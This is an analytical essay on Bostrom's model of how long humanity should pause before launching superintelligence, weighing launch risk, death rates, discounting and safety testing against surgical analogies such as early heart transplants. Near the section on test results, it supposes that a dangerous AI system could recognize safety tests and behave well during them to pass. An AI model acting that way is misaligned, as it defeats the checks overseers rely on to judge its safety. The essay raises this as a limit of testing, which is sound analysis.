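Low demand for preservation, though partly due to cost and disbelief, is a good reason to doubt that it could soon protect most of humanity, but not for an individual to prefer a risky AI launch. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a 1% chance of being revived to live another 1,400 years adds 14 years to a dying patient's life expectancy. Someone who rejects preservation as too speculative, or because he might wake up friendless in a world he hates, should have similar doubts about a risky launch that might give him the same 1,400 years.

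Bostrom expected longevity medicine to win support more easily than preservation, but said that progress had been slow and that expensive treatments would take time to reach the whole world. He thought AI might speed up progress before anyone built superintelligence. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when the AI available to medical researchers would be most capable.

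### What if death rates fall before the launch?

Bostrom models a world in which medicine succeeds first. He supposes that AGI becomes available and people choose how long to pause before launching it. Safety research progresses very quickly in the first months of the pause and more slowly later. He compares a constant death rate with one that doubles and one that immediately drops to 1 in 1,400 a year, the rate he otherwise expects only after a successful launch.

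The table gives the best pause if AGI were available today. The columns are the launch risk at the start of the pause.

| Yearly chance of death during the pause | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20, discount rate 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 40, discount rate 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400, discount rate 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
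| 1 in 1,400, discount rate 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom writes that a 3% discount rate does not make pauses dramatically longer. That is fair when the launch risk is low or AGI is still some way off. If AGI were ten years away and safety research cut the risk by 5% a year until then, a launch risk that starts at 50% would call for a pause of 1.5 years instead of 1.3. But if AGI were available today, the discount rate would make the pause almost five times as long at the same starting risk, and nearly three times as long at a starting risk of 80%.

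The discount rate explains much of this. With a death rate of 2.5% and a discount rate of 3%, the future loses about 5.5% of its value for each year of delay. Ending nearly all deaths lowers that only to about 3.1%, because most of the loss comes from people's impatience, which a cure for ageing doesn't change.

They also expect life after the launch to be twice as good as life before it. Without that assumption, people who had already stopped ageing would gain nothing from the launch and should refuse any risk. With it, and an initial risk of 20%, they pause for 1.3 years, until the risk has fallen to about 10%, and then launch. People who could already expect to live for 1,400 years would therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of immediate death for everyone in return for a better quality of life, which few people would call surgery for a fatal condition.

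Bostrom adds that a cure would not have to arrive before AGI to justify waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly postpone the launch for 50 years. He says the risk of dying during the wait would then equal today's risk over less than ten years. This is too optimistic if he means that people would age at a tenth of the normal speed. Their bodies would age only nine and a half years, but they would face accidents and illness for all fifty. A sixty-year-old with a 1% yearly risk of death at the start would have about a 60% chance of dying during the wait, compared with 15% over ten years of normal ageing. His broader point still holds, though, because most younger people would survive the wait.

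One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom tries many rates of safety progress but never says how likely ordinary medicine is to lower death rates in the next 20 to 40 years. Without that estimate, a reader could take the main tables as a forecast and the falling-mortality tables as a curiosity. Bostrom does offer a rough judgment that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise, for example because of new biological weapons or a major war. He considers a medical breakthrough more plausible if AGI is several decades away.

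In his simplest model, if p is the chance that people now alive will get the 1,400 years without superintelligence, the break-even launch risk is about 97% × (1 − p). That risk falls to 87% if p is 10%, and to 49% if p is 50%. The critic is therefore right that the probability belongs in the calculation, but it has to be large to overturn the result. Recent evidence on life expectancy gives little reason to think the probability is that large.

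### How quickly would superintelligence cure ageing?

In Bostrom's models, death rates drop the moment a launch succeeds. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a slower timetable in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and suggested that human lifespan might double to about 150. In August 2026 he wrote that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. His company sells the technology he is describing, so his optimism deserves some caution.

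A lifespan of 150 would give the average person about 120 more years, which makes the break-even launch risk 67%. Amodei allows that people who lived that long might survive to see further advances. But the AI he describes is like a vast team of Nobel-level scientists, and he doesn't claim it must be far beyond human understanding. If he is right, AGI under human control might provide much of the cure without the more dangerous step to superintelligence. If AGI on that scale can't be controlled either, building it would already amount to the risky surgery.

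Amodei recognizes that cells grow at their own speed and that trials take time, but he argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. His argument has some merit. Suppose 1,000 people in their late seventies, with a 4% yearly risk of death, take a drug that halves the risk, and 1,000 others take a placebo. After a year, about 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second will have died, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. If the drug cut the risk by only a tenth, there would be about 36 deaths against 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

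But the argument is much stronger for reversing ageing than for slowing it. A drug that made people age at half speed would hardly change their death rate in the first year, and after five years would have lowered it by only about a fifth. To test such a drug, researchers would need either a long trial or a reliable measure of biological age, and before using that measure they would have to show that improving it makes people live longer. A two-year trial also can't rule out that a treatment causes a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

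The record of ordinary drugs also supports the sceptics. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that about 8% of drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 won approval in the United States, and that the successful ones took ten and a half years on average. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has long argued that drugs fail mainly because researchers choose the wrong biological target or discover harmful effects too late, and that designing molecules faster solves neither problem. A superintelligence might predict these failures far better than people can, but it would still need data about human bodies, some of which nobody has collected.

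Even a proven cure takes time to reach everyone. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in 1996, but in 2010 only about a quarter of people with the virus were receiving it. A superintelligence might build factories quickly and make the drugs cheaply, if governments allowed it.

Bostrom uses similar reasoning against medicine from near-AGI systems. He says these systems are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through extensive trials and then spread around the world. Yet he exempts superintelligence from these delays entirely. Superintelligence would probably be quicker, but assuming its treatments would arrive instantly makes waiting to build it look worse than it is.

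A delay in the cure hardly affects whether launching is better than never launching. If death rates stayed at 2.5% a year for 20 years after a successful launch and then fell to Bostrom's level, the break-even risk would still be about 95%. But someone with six months to live would bear the whole risk of the launch and almost certainly die before the treatment arrived. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year lag, so a launch today could not save most of the 170,000 people who die today.

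Postponing superintelligence would still harm people who die shortly before the cure arrives. How many people this affects depends on what is holding up the cure. If it is a lack of intelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year delays the cure by about a year. If it is slow work, such as validating measures of ageing, following patients for a decade and building clinics, people could start that work now, and some of the years spent making AI safer would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom's model assumes.

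## When does it pay to wait for a better surgeon?

The 97% break-even risk comes from comparing launching superintelligence today with never launching it. But a heart patient may also be able to wait until surgeons get better at the operation. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that researchers make AI safer each year while people go on dying. A patient who would accept a 97% risk if the only alternative were no operation may then be wise to refuse a 20% risk today, because the operation will be safer in a few months.

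### What one more year costs and gains

Let p₀ be the launch risk today, and suppose it falls at a constant rate r, so after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt). Safety progress is the fraction by which launch risk falls each year. If it is 10%, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. People die at a rate of m₀ a year before the launch and m₁ a year after a successful one. Bostrom sets these rates at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400.

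If the launch takes place after t years, people alive today have a life expectancy of

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The term before the plus sign is the number of years they can expect to live during the wait. The term after it is their chance of living until the launch, times their chance of surviving it, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best launch date, suppose that the launch risk has fallen to p and consider waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, research removes about r × p of the risk, which is worth r × p/m₁ years of life, and people also live through the year itself. But they have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost them the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch offers on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

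r × p/m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁.

Solving this for p gives the waiting threshold, the launch risk below which waiting any longer costs more than it gains:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The best delay is the time the launch risk takes to fall from p₀ to that level:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk is already below the threshold, it is best not to wait. If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and waiting does not lower the risk, so the threshold equals the break-even risk of 97%.

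If the launch risk is 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, the waiting threshold is 32%, and the risk takes 8.8 years to fall that far. Launching then gives people a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching today. About a fifth of them die during the wait, so the chance that someone now alive reaches the long life rises only from 50% to 55%.

The exact date therefore matters little to the people in the model. If they waited 20 years, their life expectancy would be 713 years, about 8% less than at the best date but still more than if they launched today. The chance that the launch kills everyone would be 18%, down by almost half from the best date.

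### Three patients

Binder (2021), whom Bostrom cites, modeled the same question for civilization. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes until someone launches a superintelligence, which either makes humanity permanently safe or causes its extinction. Only the chance of reaching safety counts, so the years before the launch have no value of their own. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year's proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than the yearly risk from other causes.

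If launch risk falls at a constant rate, Binder's waiting threshold is m₀/(m₀ + r), where m₀ here is civilization's yearly hazard. This is Bostrom's formula with m₁ set to zero, so we can compare a heart patient, an average living person and a civilization with one formula. In the table, each faces an operation whose risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The civilization has a yearly hazard of 0.1%, close to Ord's estimate for dangers other than AI. The results are calculated from the formulas and are not forecasts.

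| Patient | Life expectancy if untreated | Life expectancy if cured | Waiting threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patient | 6 months | 10 years | 90% | None |
| Average living person | 40 years | 1,400 years | 19% | 8 months |
| Civilization | 1,000 years | Unlimited | 0.9% | 29 years |

The heart patient should have the operation now. He would have reason to wait only if surgeons were improving fast enough to cut the risk by nearly half every month. Civilization should wait for decades, even though the operation offers it an unlimited future, because it loses so little by waiting.

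A 29-year wait would raise civilization's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. About a quarter of the people now alive would die during that time, so the average chance that someone alive today reaches the long life would fall from 80% to about 74%. The interests of civilization and the living conflict, but the living would lose less than one might expect from the gap between eight months and 29 years.

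The next table varies the starting risk and the rate of safety progress.

| Starting risk | Safety progress per year | Best wait for the average person | Best wait for civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |

Civilization's best wait also depends on its hazard. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, the best wait is 8 years if the hazard is 1% a year and 51 years if it is 0.01%. For individuals, it depends on how long they have left to live. Someone with five years left has a waiting threshold of 65% and should want the launch now, while someone with 70 years left has a threshold of 11% and should prefer to wait more than five years. Bostrom concludes that, in general, people who are old, sick or poor should want an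 earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

Bostrom's paper assumes that success would give people 1,400 years of life, and a higher figure would not change the best wait much. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, raising it to a million years shortens the best wait only from eight months to five. With a 50% starting risk, the wait is still about nine years. A longer life makes it worse to die before the launch, but it also makes it worse to die in the launch, and these effects nearly cancel out. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper called the 1,400 years arbitrary and mistakenly said that with a million or a billion years, the model would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Lowering the figure makes more difference. If success gave people 80 years, the average person should wait seven years.

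The death rate matters much more. For a delay of about a decade, the true rate is a little under 1% a year, while Bostrom uses 2.5%. With the lower rate, the waiting threshold for the average person falls from 19% to about 8%, and the best wait grows from eight months to about nine years. Correcting the rate doesn't change the moral assumptions, and the calculation still counts only the living.

Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If safety progress is only 2% a year, a civilization with a 0.1% hazard has a waiting threshold of nearly 5%. He also pointed out that a government thinking of its own survival would accept more risk than humanity should. With 10% safety progress, a government that fears war and puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year has a threshold of about 9%, compared with 0.9% for humanity. Spreading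 a safety technique can therefore increase the danger. If researchers publish one that cuts the launch risk from 12% to 6%, the government has reason to launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait.

### Fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The average person's best wait is short when safety research moves either very slowly or very quickly, as the table shows for a starting risk of 50%.

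| Safety progress per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance that a person now alive reaches the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 55% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 64% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 88% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 95% |
| 99% | 12 months | 0.5% | 97% |

When safety progress is 1% a year, waiting a year would lower the launch risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people would die, so it is better to launch immediately. When progress is 99% a year, a 12-month wait removes nearly all the risk, so waiting longer would gain little. The best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is between 7% and 8% a year.

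Under the model, then, launching soon can be the best choice both for someone who thinks the safety problem is nearly solved and for someone who thinks it is close to hopeless. A heart patient might reasonably have a dangerous operation now because surgeons have stopped improving. As a policy for humanity, this reasoning is alarming because it makes failure in safety research a reason to hurry. On the impersonal view, slow progress justifies launching soon only when it is far slower. A civilization with a 0.1% hazard and a 50% launch risk should wait unless safety progress is below about 0.1% a year.

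When the launch risk is extremely high, the model's results for people alive today are hard to take seriously. If the risk is 99% and research can't lower it, the model implies that they should never launch. If it is 95% and falls by 0.1% a year, the model implies that they should wait 17 years and then launch at a risk of about 93%.

A LessWrong reader found a misprint in Bostrom's table of waiting times. It seems to be a copying error, because the same figure is correct for a launch risk of 80%. It doesn't affect the formula or the paper's main conclusions.

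The assumption of a constant rate of safety progress is more important, because it implies that research can eventually bring the launch risk as close to zero as anyone likes. But research may be unable to remove part of the risk, for instance because nobody can test in advance how a system far more capable than people will behave. Suppose the launch risk is 20%, and research removes a tenth of the risk above 10% each year but can never bring the total below 10%. The average person's waiting threshold is then 27%, which is higher than the current risk, so he should launch immediately. Civilization should still wait about 23 years, by which time the risk would be just under 11%.

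People are also unsure how fast research will go, which is a reason to wait. Suppose the launch risk is 50%, and research is equally likely to be stuck or to cut the risk by 20% a year. If people wait one year to find out and research is stuck, their chance of reaching the long life falls from 50% to 49%. If research is working, they can keep waiting until the risk is about 10%, and their chance rises to 75%. Launching today because progress has been slow so far would avoid a one-point loss if research is stuck, but give up a 25-point gain if it is working.

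### Discounting

Discounting changes the waiting threshold as well as the break-even risk. If people discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, the threshold becomes

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

People who discount the future have a lower risk threshold for launching, so they should wait longer. Launching would risk the next few decades, which they value highly, for centuries that they value much less. With a 20% launch risk and 10% safety progress, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 19% to 15% and lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

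Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good as life today, and finally that each extra year is worth less than the one before. The table shows how the best length of wait changes as he adds these assumptions one at a time.

| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
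| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% risk, 1% progress | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80% risk, 1% progress | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

He concludes that these changes shift the best date in predictable directions "without overturning the basic result". That is fair when safety progress is 10% a year. But when it is 1% and the launch risk is 50%, the advice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years and then back to launching now. People who think the risk is high and research is slow, as many critics of the AI companies do, can get almost any answer from the model by changing how they value the future.

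For anyone now living, the longest waits in Bostrom's tables amount to never launching. With a 3% discount rate, an 80% launch risk and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year would leave about one person in four million alive by then. Real people age, so none would be left.

Discounting can also bring the launch forward. An impatient person cares less about a longer life but also dislikes waiting for a better one. In the case with 10% safety progress, a 3% discount rate makes people launch earlier if life after the launch is more than about a quarter better than life today. If life after the launch were infinitely better, the waiting threshold would be 34% with discounting and 19% without.

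This also limits how far a wonderful future can justify haste. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, a person who discounts at 3% should wait whenever the launch risk is above 34%, because waiting would improve his chance of living to enjoy it.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A surgeon can learn more from examining the patient than from reading about similar patients. Bostrom thinks the same may be true of AI safety research, so progress in his model of a pause is fastest at the start. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can study the system itself in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with their work. Progress slows after they have solved the easier problems.

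In his main scenarios, the launch risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available and by 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that. With the 5% figure, a launch risk of 50% drops to 35% after 0.3 years and 26% after 1.3 years, but takes five more years to reach 20%.

The best pause often ends when safety progress slows. Suppose the discount rate is 3% and life is twice as good after the launch. While safety progress is 25% a year, waiting is better only if the risk is above about 12%. When progress drops to 5%, that threshold rises to 37%. A risk that started at 50% has fallen to 26% by then, so launching at once becomes the better choice. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years appear repeatedly in Bostrom's tables because he assumes progress slows at those times.

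The conclusion that pauses should be brief is therefore less informative than it looks. If the period of 25% progress lasted three years instead of one, the person in the example should pause for 3.3 years instead of 1.3. Bostrom has reasons to expect early gains to be large and later ones small, but he offers no evidence for how long each period lasts. The model does support pausing while research is making the system much safer and reconsidering once it no longer is.

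Bostrom thinks it can make sense to hurry towards AGI and save the time for a pause just after it arrives, because time spent then improves safety more than the same time spent earlier or later. "Swift to harbor, slow to berth" summarizes this advice. A ship can cross open water quickly but must slow down near the dock, where a mistake does the most damage and the crew can see what they need to avoid.

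In one of his scenarios, AGI would normally be 20 years away, the launch risk starts at 50%, and safety progress is 5% a year until AGI arrives. If developers could build AGI immediately, the model's best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. If they let AGI arrive on schedule, the best plan would be to pause for 11 months and launch at a risk of about 10%. Building AGI immediately would therefore bring the launch forward by almost 20 years but make it about two and a half times as risky.

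A more realistic estimate than Bostrom's is that about a sixth of people now alive would die during the extra years of waiting. His death rate implies nearly two-fifths, which makes hurrying look good for the living. With the lower figure, a person now alive has a little under a three-in-four chance of reaching the long life on either plan. The case for hurrying then depends on impatience, or on how much better life would be afterwards, while hurrying still raises the chance of human extinction from the launch by 16 percentage points.

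The calculation also assumes that a rushed AGI would be no more dangerous than one built carefully, apart from the missing years of safety research. But a crash programme could easily produce a system that its makers understand less well. Bostrom thinks the date of AGI is hard to change much, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition. He thinks decision-makers may have more control over the pause.

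A commenter on LessWrong called this approach "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after a film about street racing. He pictured a driver who speeds towards a cliff, pulls the handbrake at the last second and slides along the edge. The comparison with a ship understates this danger, because a captain knows where the dock is and that his engines will slow down on command. AI developers may not recognize the last safe point until they have passed it, and each would have to trust its rivals to slow down too.

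### Letting test results decide

A patient who can have regular scans doesn't have to fix the date of an operation years ahead. In his most elaborate model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it first becomes available. The launch risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, which makes the average 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails equals its launch risk at that moment.

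The first test comes about two months into the pause, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a pass lowers the estimated risk to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. A single pass is far from proof of safety, since even a system that started with a 99% risk would pass about one time in five.

In one scenario, the best plan without tests is to pause for 3.9 years whatever the system is like. With tests, the best plan delays a system that started with a 1% risk by 1.4 years on average, and one that started with a 99% risk by 8.9 years. Testing raises the average wait to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

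Testing can make the launch riskier on average. If progress in the later years of the pause is 10% a year instead of 5%, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average launch risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People in the model accept the extra risk because good test results let them get the benefits sooner.

The improvement is modest, at most about 4% by Bostrom's measure of how good the outcome is. He says this is because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. In the scenario with the five-year average wait, researchers run only four tests in the first six years. Better tests would help more and could also show researchers what to fix. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

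His model may also overestimate how useful the tests are, because it assumes that a dangerous system has a fresh chance of failing each one. A system that could recognize tests and behave well during them might pass every time. Repeating the same kind of test would then raise people's confidence without giving them new information. Similarly, repeating a scan that can't detect a particular tumour doesn't help a doctor find it.

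### Would people postpone the launch forever?

The LessWrong reader who tested how concern for later generations affects the model also worried that the launch might never come. Suppose the best plan for people now alive is to wait three years. After one year, some of them have died and others have been born, so the people alive then still have 40 years left on average. He thought that if they reran the model, the best plan would again be to wait three years, and the same would happen every year after that.

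In Bostrom's basic model, the best launch date doesn't move back as time passes. It is best to launch once the risk falls to a certain level, and the risk keeps falling towards that level. If the launch risk is 50% today and safety progress cuts it by 5% a year, the best wait is 8.8 years. A year later, the risk is 47.5% and the best wait is 7.8 years. New births don't change this as long as the average death rate stays the same.

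With more realistic death rates, the date does slip somewhat. Any fixed group of people gets older, so its death rate rises, but births keep the rate for everyone alive at about 0.8% a year. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, a plan for the people alive today would have them wait about nine years. If each year's population decided afresh, the wait would be about 11 years. The reader was right that a rule that counts only the living allows this slippage, but here it adds about two years rather than delaying forever.

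Bostrom discusses a more serious form of the problem in a footnote. He describes someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. An ordinary discount rate would explain this hesitation only if it were about 50% per minute, which would be absurd for any other decision. Many people give special weight to the immediate future, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. People who discount this way might postpone an AI launch when the date arrived, choose a new date, and postpone again when that date came.

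He adds that endless delay could happen even if everyone were consistent. The people who control the launch might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so benefit from waiting. By the time they grew old, younger people with their own reasons for delay would have replaced them.

A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country is an extreme case for the timing formula. She already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so m₀ − m₁ is zero, and so is the waiting threshold. Unless the launch would improve her life in some other way, she loses nothing by waiting another year, however safe the launch has become. She would still want it to happen before she grew old. But a committee that kept replacing its members so that they were always twenty would never launch, even though every member would later regret the delay.

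Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent excessive delay in most cases. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide freedom to choose the launch date. Such a body could commit in advance to launching once the risk fell below a stated level, but the commitment would have little effect if its members couldn't agree on how to measure the risk.

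## What happened when real patients could wait for safer surgery?

Doctors have often had to choose between a dangerous operation now and a safer one later. For some operations, they have run trials in which patients were randomly chosen for early surgery, so we can check which patients were right to wait.

### The first heart transplants

On 3 December 1967, the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first transplant of a heart from one person to another. His patient, Louis Washkansky, was a bedridden 53-year-old with diabetes and severe heart failure. *Christiaan Barnard* (Cooper, 2018) reports that Washkansky readily accepted the operation because he knew he had no other way to stay alive. The new heart worked well, but after about twelve days his lungs began to look abnormal on X-rays. Barnard's team blamed rejection and gave him more of the drugs that suppress the immune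 system. Washkansky actually had pneumonia, which the drugs made worse, and he died 18 days after the operation.

The American surgeons Norman Shumway and Richard Lower could have performed the first human heart transplant, since they had already transplanted hearts in dogs. *Pioneer Heart Surgeon Christiaan Barnard Dies* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) reports that they waited partly because the law on when a donor was dead was unclear and partly because they thought the available drugs could not control rejection. They were right about the drugs. Surgeons around the world rushed to copy Barnard, and *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* (Brink and Hassoulas, 2009) gives the results.

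| Year of operation | Transplants | Alive after one month | Alive after one year | Alive after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102 | 54 | 19 | 10 |
| 1969 | 48 | 28 | 7 | 6 |
| 1970 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Only 18% of these patients lived for a year. A team in Texas stopped after about two years, when 27% of its 26 patients had survived that long (Dandel, 2022, *Transplantation versus Long-Term Left- or Bi-Ventricular Assist Device Implantation*). During the 1970s only four major centres kept going, in Cape Town, Stanford, Virginia and Paris.

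Whether the early operations were a bad bet depends on how long the patients would have lived without them. Interpolating between the survival figures gives an average of about six months lived in the first two years after surgery. Barnard estimated in 1969 that his first five patients would have lived about 30 days without a transplant. If he was right, even these dreadful results were an improvement for people that ill. A few patients did far better, including his fifth, who lived almost 13 years, and his sixth, who lived more than 23. But someone with two or three years left would probably have died sooner by having a transplant in 1968.

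The operation then slowly became safer. In 1973, doctors at Stanford began taking tiny samples of the transplanted heart through a vein, which let them detect rejection early. By 1974, they had raised two-year survival from 26% to 40%. The drug cyclosporin brought a bigger improvement by making severe rejection much rarer. Surgeons first used it in 1978, for kidney transplants, and Stanford began using it for hearts in 1980, as *History of Heart Transplantation* describes. By 2001, about 87% of American heart transplant patients lived at least a year and 75% at least five.

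Hardly anyone dying of heart failure in 1968 lived to benefit from the pause. It helped later patients, many of whom were still healthy when most hospitals stopped operating. Waiting for a better surgeon was good policy for heart patients as a group, but it would not have helped Washkansky, for the same reason that a dying person has a much higher waiting threshold than a civilization.

The operation also would not have become safe if everyone had waited. Hillel Laks, a heart surgeon at UCLA, thought progress would have been far slower without Barnard's early attempts. The work at Stanford supports him, because doctors there learned from treating patients how to monitor rejection. Cyclosporin supports him less, because it was shown to work in kidney transplants. Heart surgeons learned much of what they needed to know from that operation, where failure was less often fatal because patients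 could usually go back to dialysis.

Barnard defended the gamble with a comparison much like Bostrom's. A man chased by a lion to a river full of crocodiles will jump in and hope to swim across, he said, but "you would not accept such odds if there were no lion". Today in Science History's *Heart Transplant Quotes* gives this wording, citing a 2005 nursing textbook. Abrahams's *Christiaan Barnard* also quotes him second-hand but has "never" instead of "not", so his exact words are uncertain.

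The lion comparison works for Washkansky because he was close to death. Most people now alive are more like someone who has time to look for a safer option.

### Aneurysms that surgeons could watch

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery where it runs through the belly. If it bursts, the patient usually dies. A surgeon can replace the weak section beforehand, but some patients die from the operation. Small aneurysms rarely burst but often grow, so doctors disagreed about when to operate.

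Two large trials settled most of the disagreement. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial began recruiting in 1991 and enrolled 1,090 patients. The American ADAM trial began a year later and enrolled 1,136. Both randomly assigned patients to early surgery or to regular ultrasound scans, followed by surgery if the aneurysm reached 5.5 cm. *The – Not – So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* reports that the trials published their results in 1998 and 2002, and that neither found that early open surgery on smaller aneurysms improved survival.

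In the early-surgery groups, the operation killed 5.8% of patients in the British trial and 2.7% in the American one. Waiting was no worse than early surgery even in the American trial, where the operation's death rate was about half as high. Only about 0.6% of unrepaired aneurysms in that trial burst each year. About three in five of the patients who began with scans eventually had the operation, so for most of them waiting meant delaying surgery rather than refusing it.

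Later experience suggests that waiting is even safer than the trials implied. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* followed 18,652 men in a British screening programme. While under surveillance, 980 of them died, but only 29 died of a ruptured aneurysm. The overall death rate was 1.96 per 100 men per year, which means the men waited about 50,000 years in total and their yearly chance of dying from a rupture was about 0.06%. At that rate, a man would have to wait 47 years to face the same risk of death that the American patients faced in one operation. The cause of death was unknown for 103 men, but even if all of them had died of a rupture, the yearly risk would have been below 0.3%.

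The advice reverses for large aneurysms. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* cites a study from about 50 years earlier in which 49% of patients with aneurysms over 6 cm were alive five years after surgery, compared with 17% of those whom doctors only observed. Surgeons may have picked the healthier patients, which would exaggerate the benefit of surgery. But larger aneurysms are clearly more dangerous. Among patients too unwell for surgery, about 3.5% of aneurysms between 5.5 and 6 cm burst each year, compared with 6.3% of those over 7 cm.

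The one apparent advantage of early surgery was that, after eight years, fewer people in the British early-surgery group had died. *Aneurysms*, a history of the field, attributes this to healthier habits, especially around smoking. If that is right, patients could have had the benefit without the operation.

Some of those who waited got a better operation. Surgeons learned to repair aneurysms from the inside, by passing a tube through an artery in the groin. In two trials published in 2004, patients did better in the short term after this procedure than after open surgery, although they more often needed further treatment later. In two later trials, repairing small aneurysms early did not improve survival, even with this safer method.

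Patients could wait safely because doctors could cheaply measure the width of the artery and knew roughly how it related to the chance of a rupture. A doctor could tell a patient to come back in six months and say in advance what result would lead to surgery. AI developers would need a similar measurement of danger, and would need to know how it related to the risk of catastrophe before one had happened.

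### Bypass surgery

In a coronary bypass, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery in the heart. The patients in the early randomised trials of this surgery were much healthier than the one in Bostrom's analogy. In 1994, Salim Yusuf and his co-authors pooled seven of these trials, with 2,649 patients who joined between 1972 and 1984. Of those who started on medicines alone, about 84% were alive five years later. That is a death rate of about 3.4% a year, close to the 2.5% Bostrom assumes for the average living person.

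For people with this prognosis, bypass surgery was a modest success. In the pooled analysis reported in *The magnitude of the survival benefit of internal thoracic artery grafting*, about 3.2% of surgical patients died within 30 days, but after five years total mortality was 5.6 percentage points lower in the surgical group than in the group that started on medicines. The gap was 5.9 points at seven years and 4.1 at ten, and it had disappeared by twelve. Over the first ten years, surgery added an average of about four months of life. The benefit faded partly because about two in five patients who started on medicines had a bypass within ten years.

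Surgery helped some patients much more than others. It cut the odds of dying within five years by about two-thirds for patients with a narrowed left main artery, which supplies much of the heart. For those with only one or two narrowed vessels, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. When Yusuf and his co-authors grouped patients by overall risk, surgery gave the high-risk group about nine extra months of life over ten years, the moderate-risk group about five, and the low-risk group none.

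So the sickest patients had the most to gain from surgery, even though it was often more dangerous for them. *Preoperative ejection fraction as a predictor of survival after coronary artery bypass* finds the same for patients whose hearts pump weakly. They are more likely than others to die or suffer complications after a bypass, but they live longer with one than with medicines alone.

Some cardiologists doubt that the 1994 result still holds, because the trials took place before doctors widely used statins or procedures that open arteries from the inside. Better treatment without surgery makes waiting safer and reduces the benefit of operating. But surgery has improved too. *Impact of Post-Operative Infection after CABG on Long-Term Survival* reports that among 37,520 people who had a first bypass in Sweden between 2006 and 2017, 2.8% died within six months, a smaller share than died in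 the first month alone in the older trials. Because both treatments keep changing, doctors have to compare them again.

### What a single launch would lack

Doctors know the risk of a bypass because they have performed many of them. If 100 patients in a row survive an operation, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk of death is below about 3%. After only one operation, which the patient survives, the surgeon can be equally confident only that the risk is below 95%. A single worldwide launch of superintelligence would provide at most one such observation, and only after everyone had taken the risk. There would also be no control group, since nobody can launch superintelligence for a random half of humanity.

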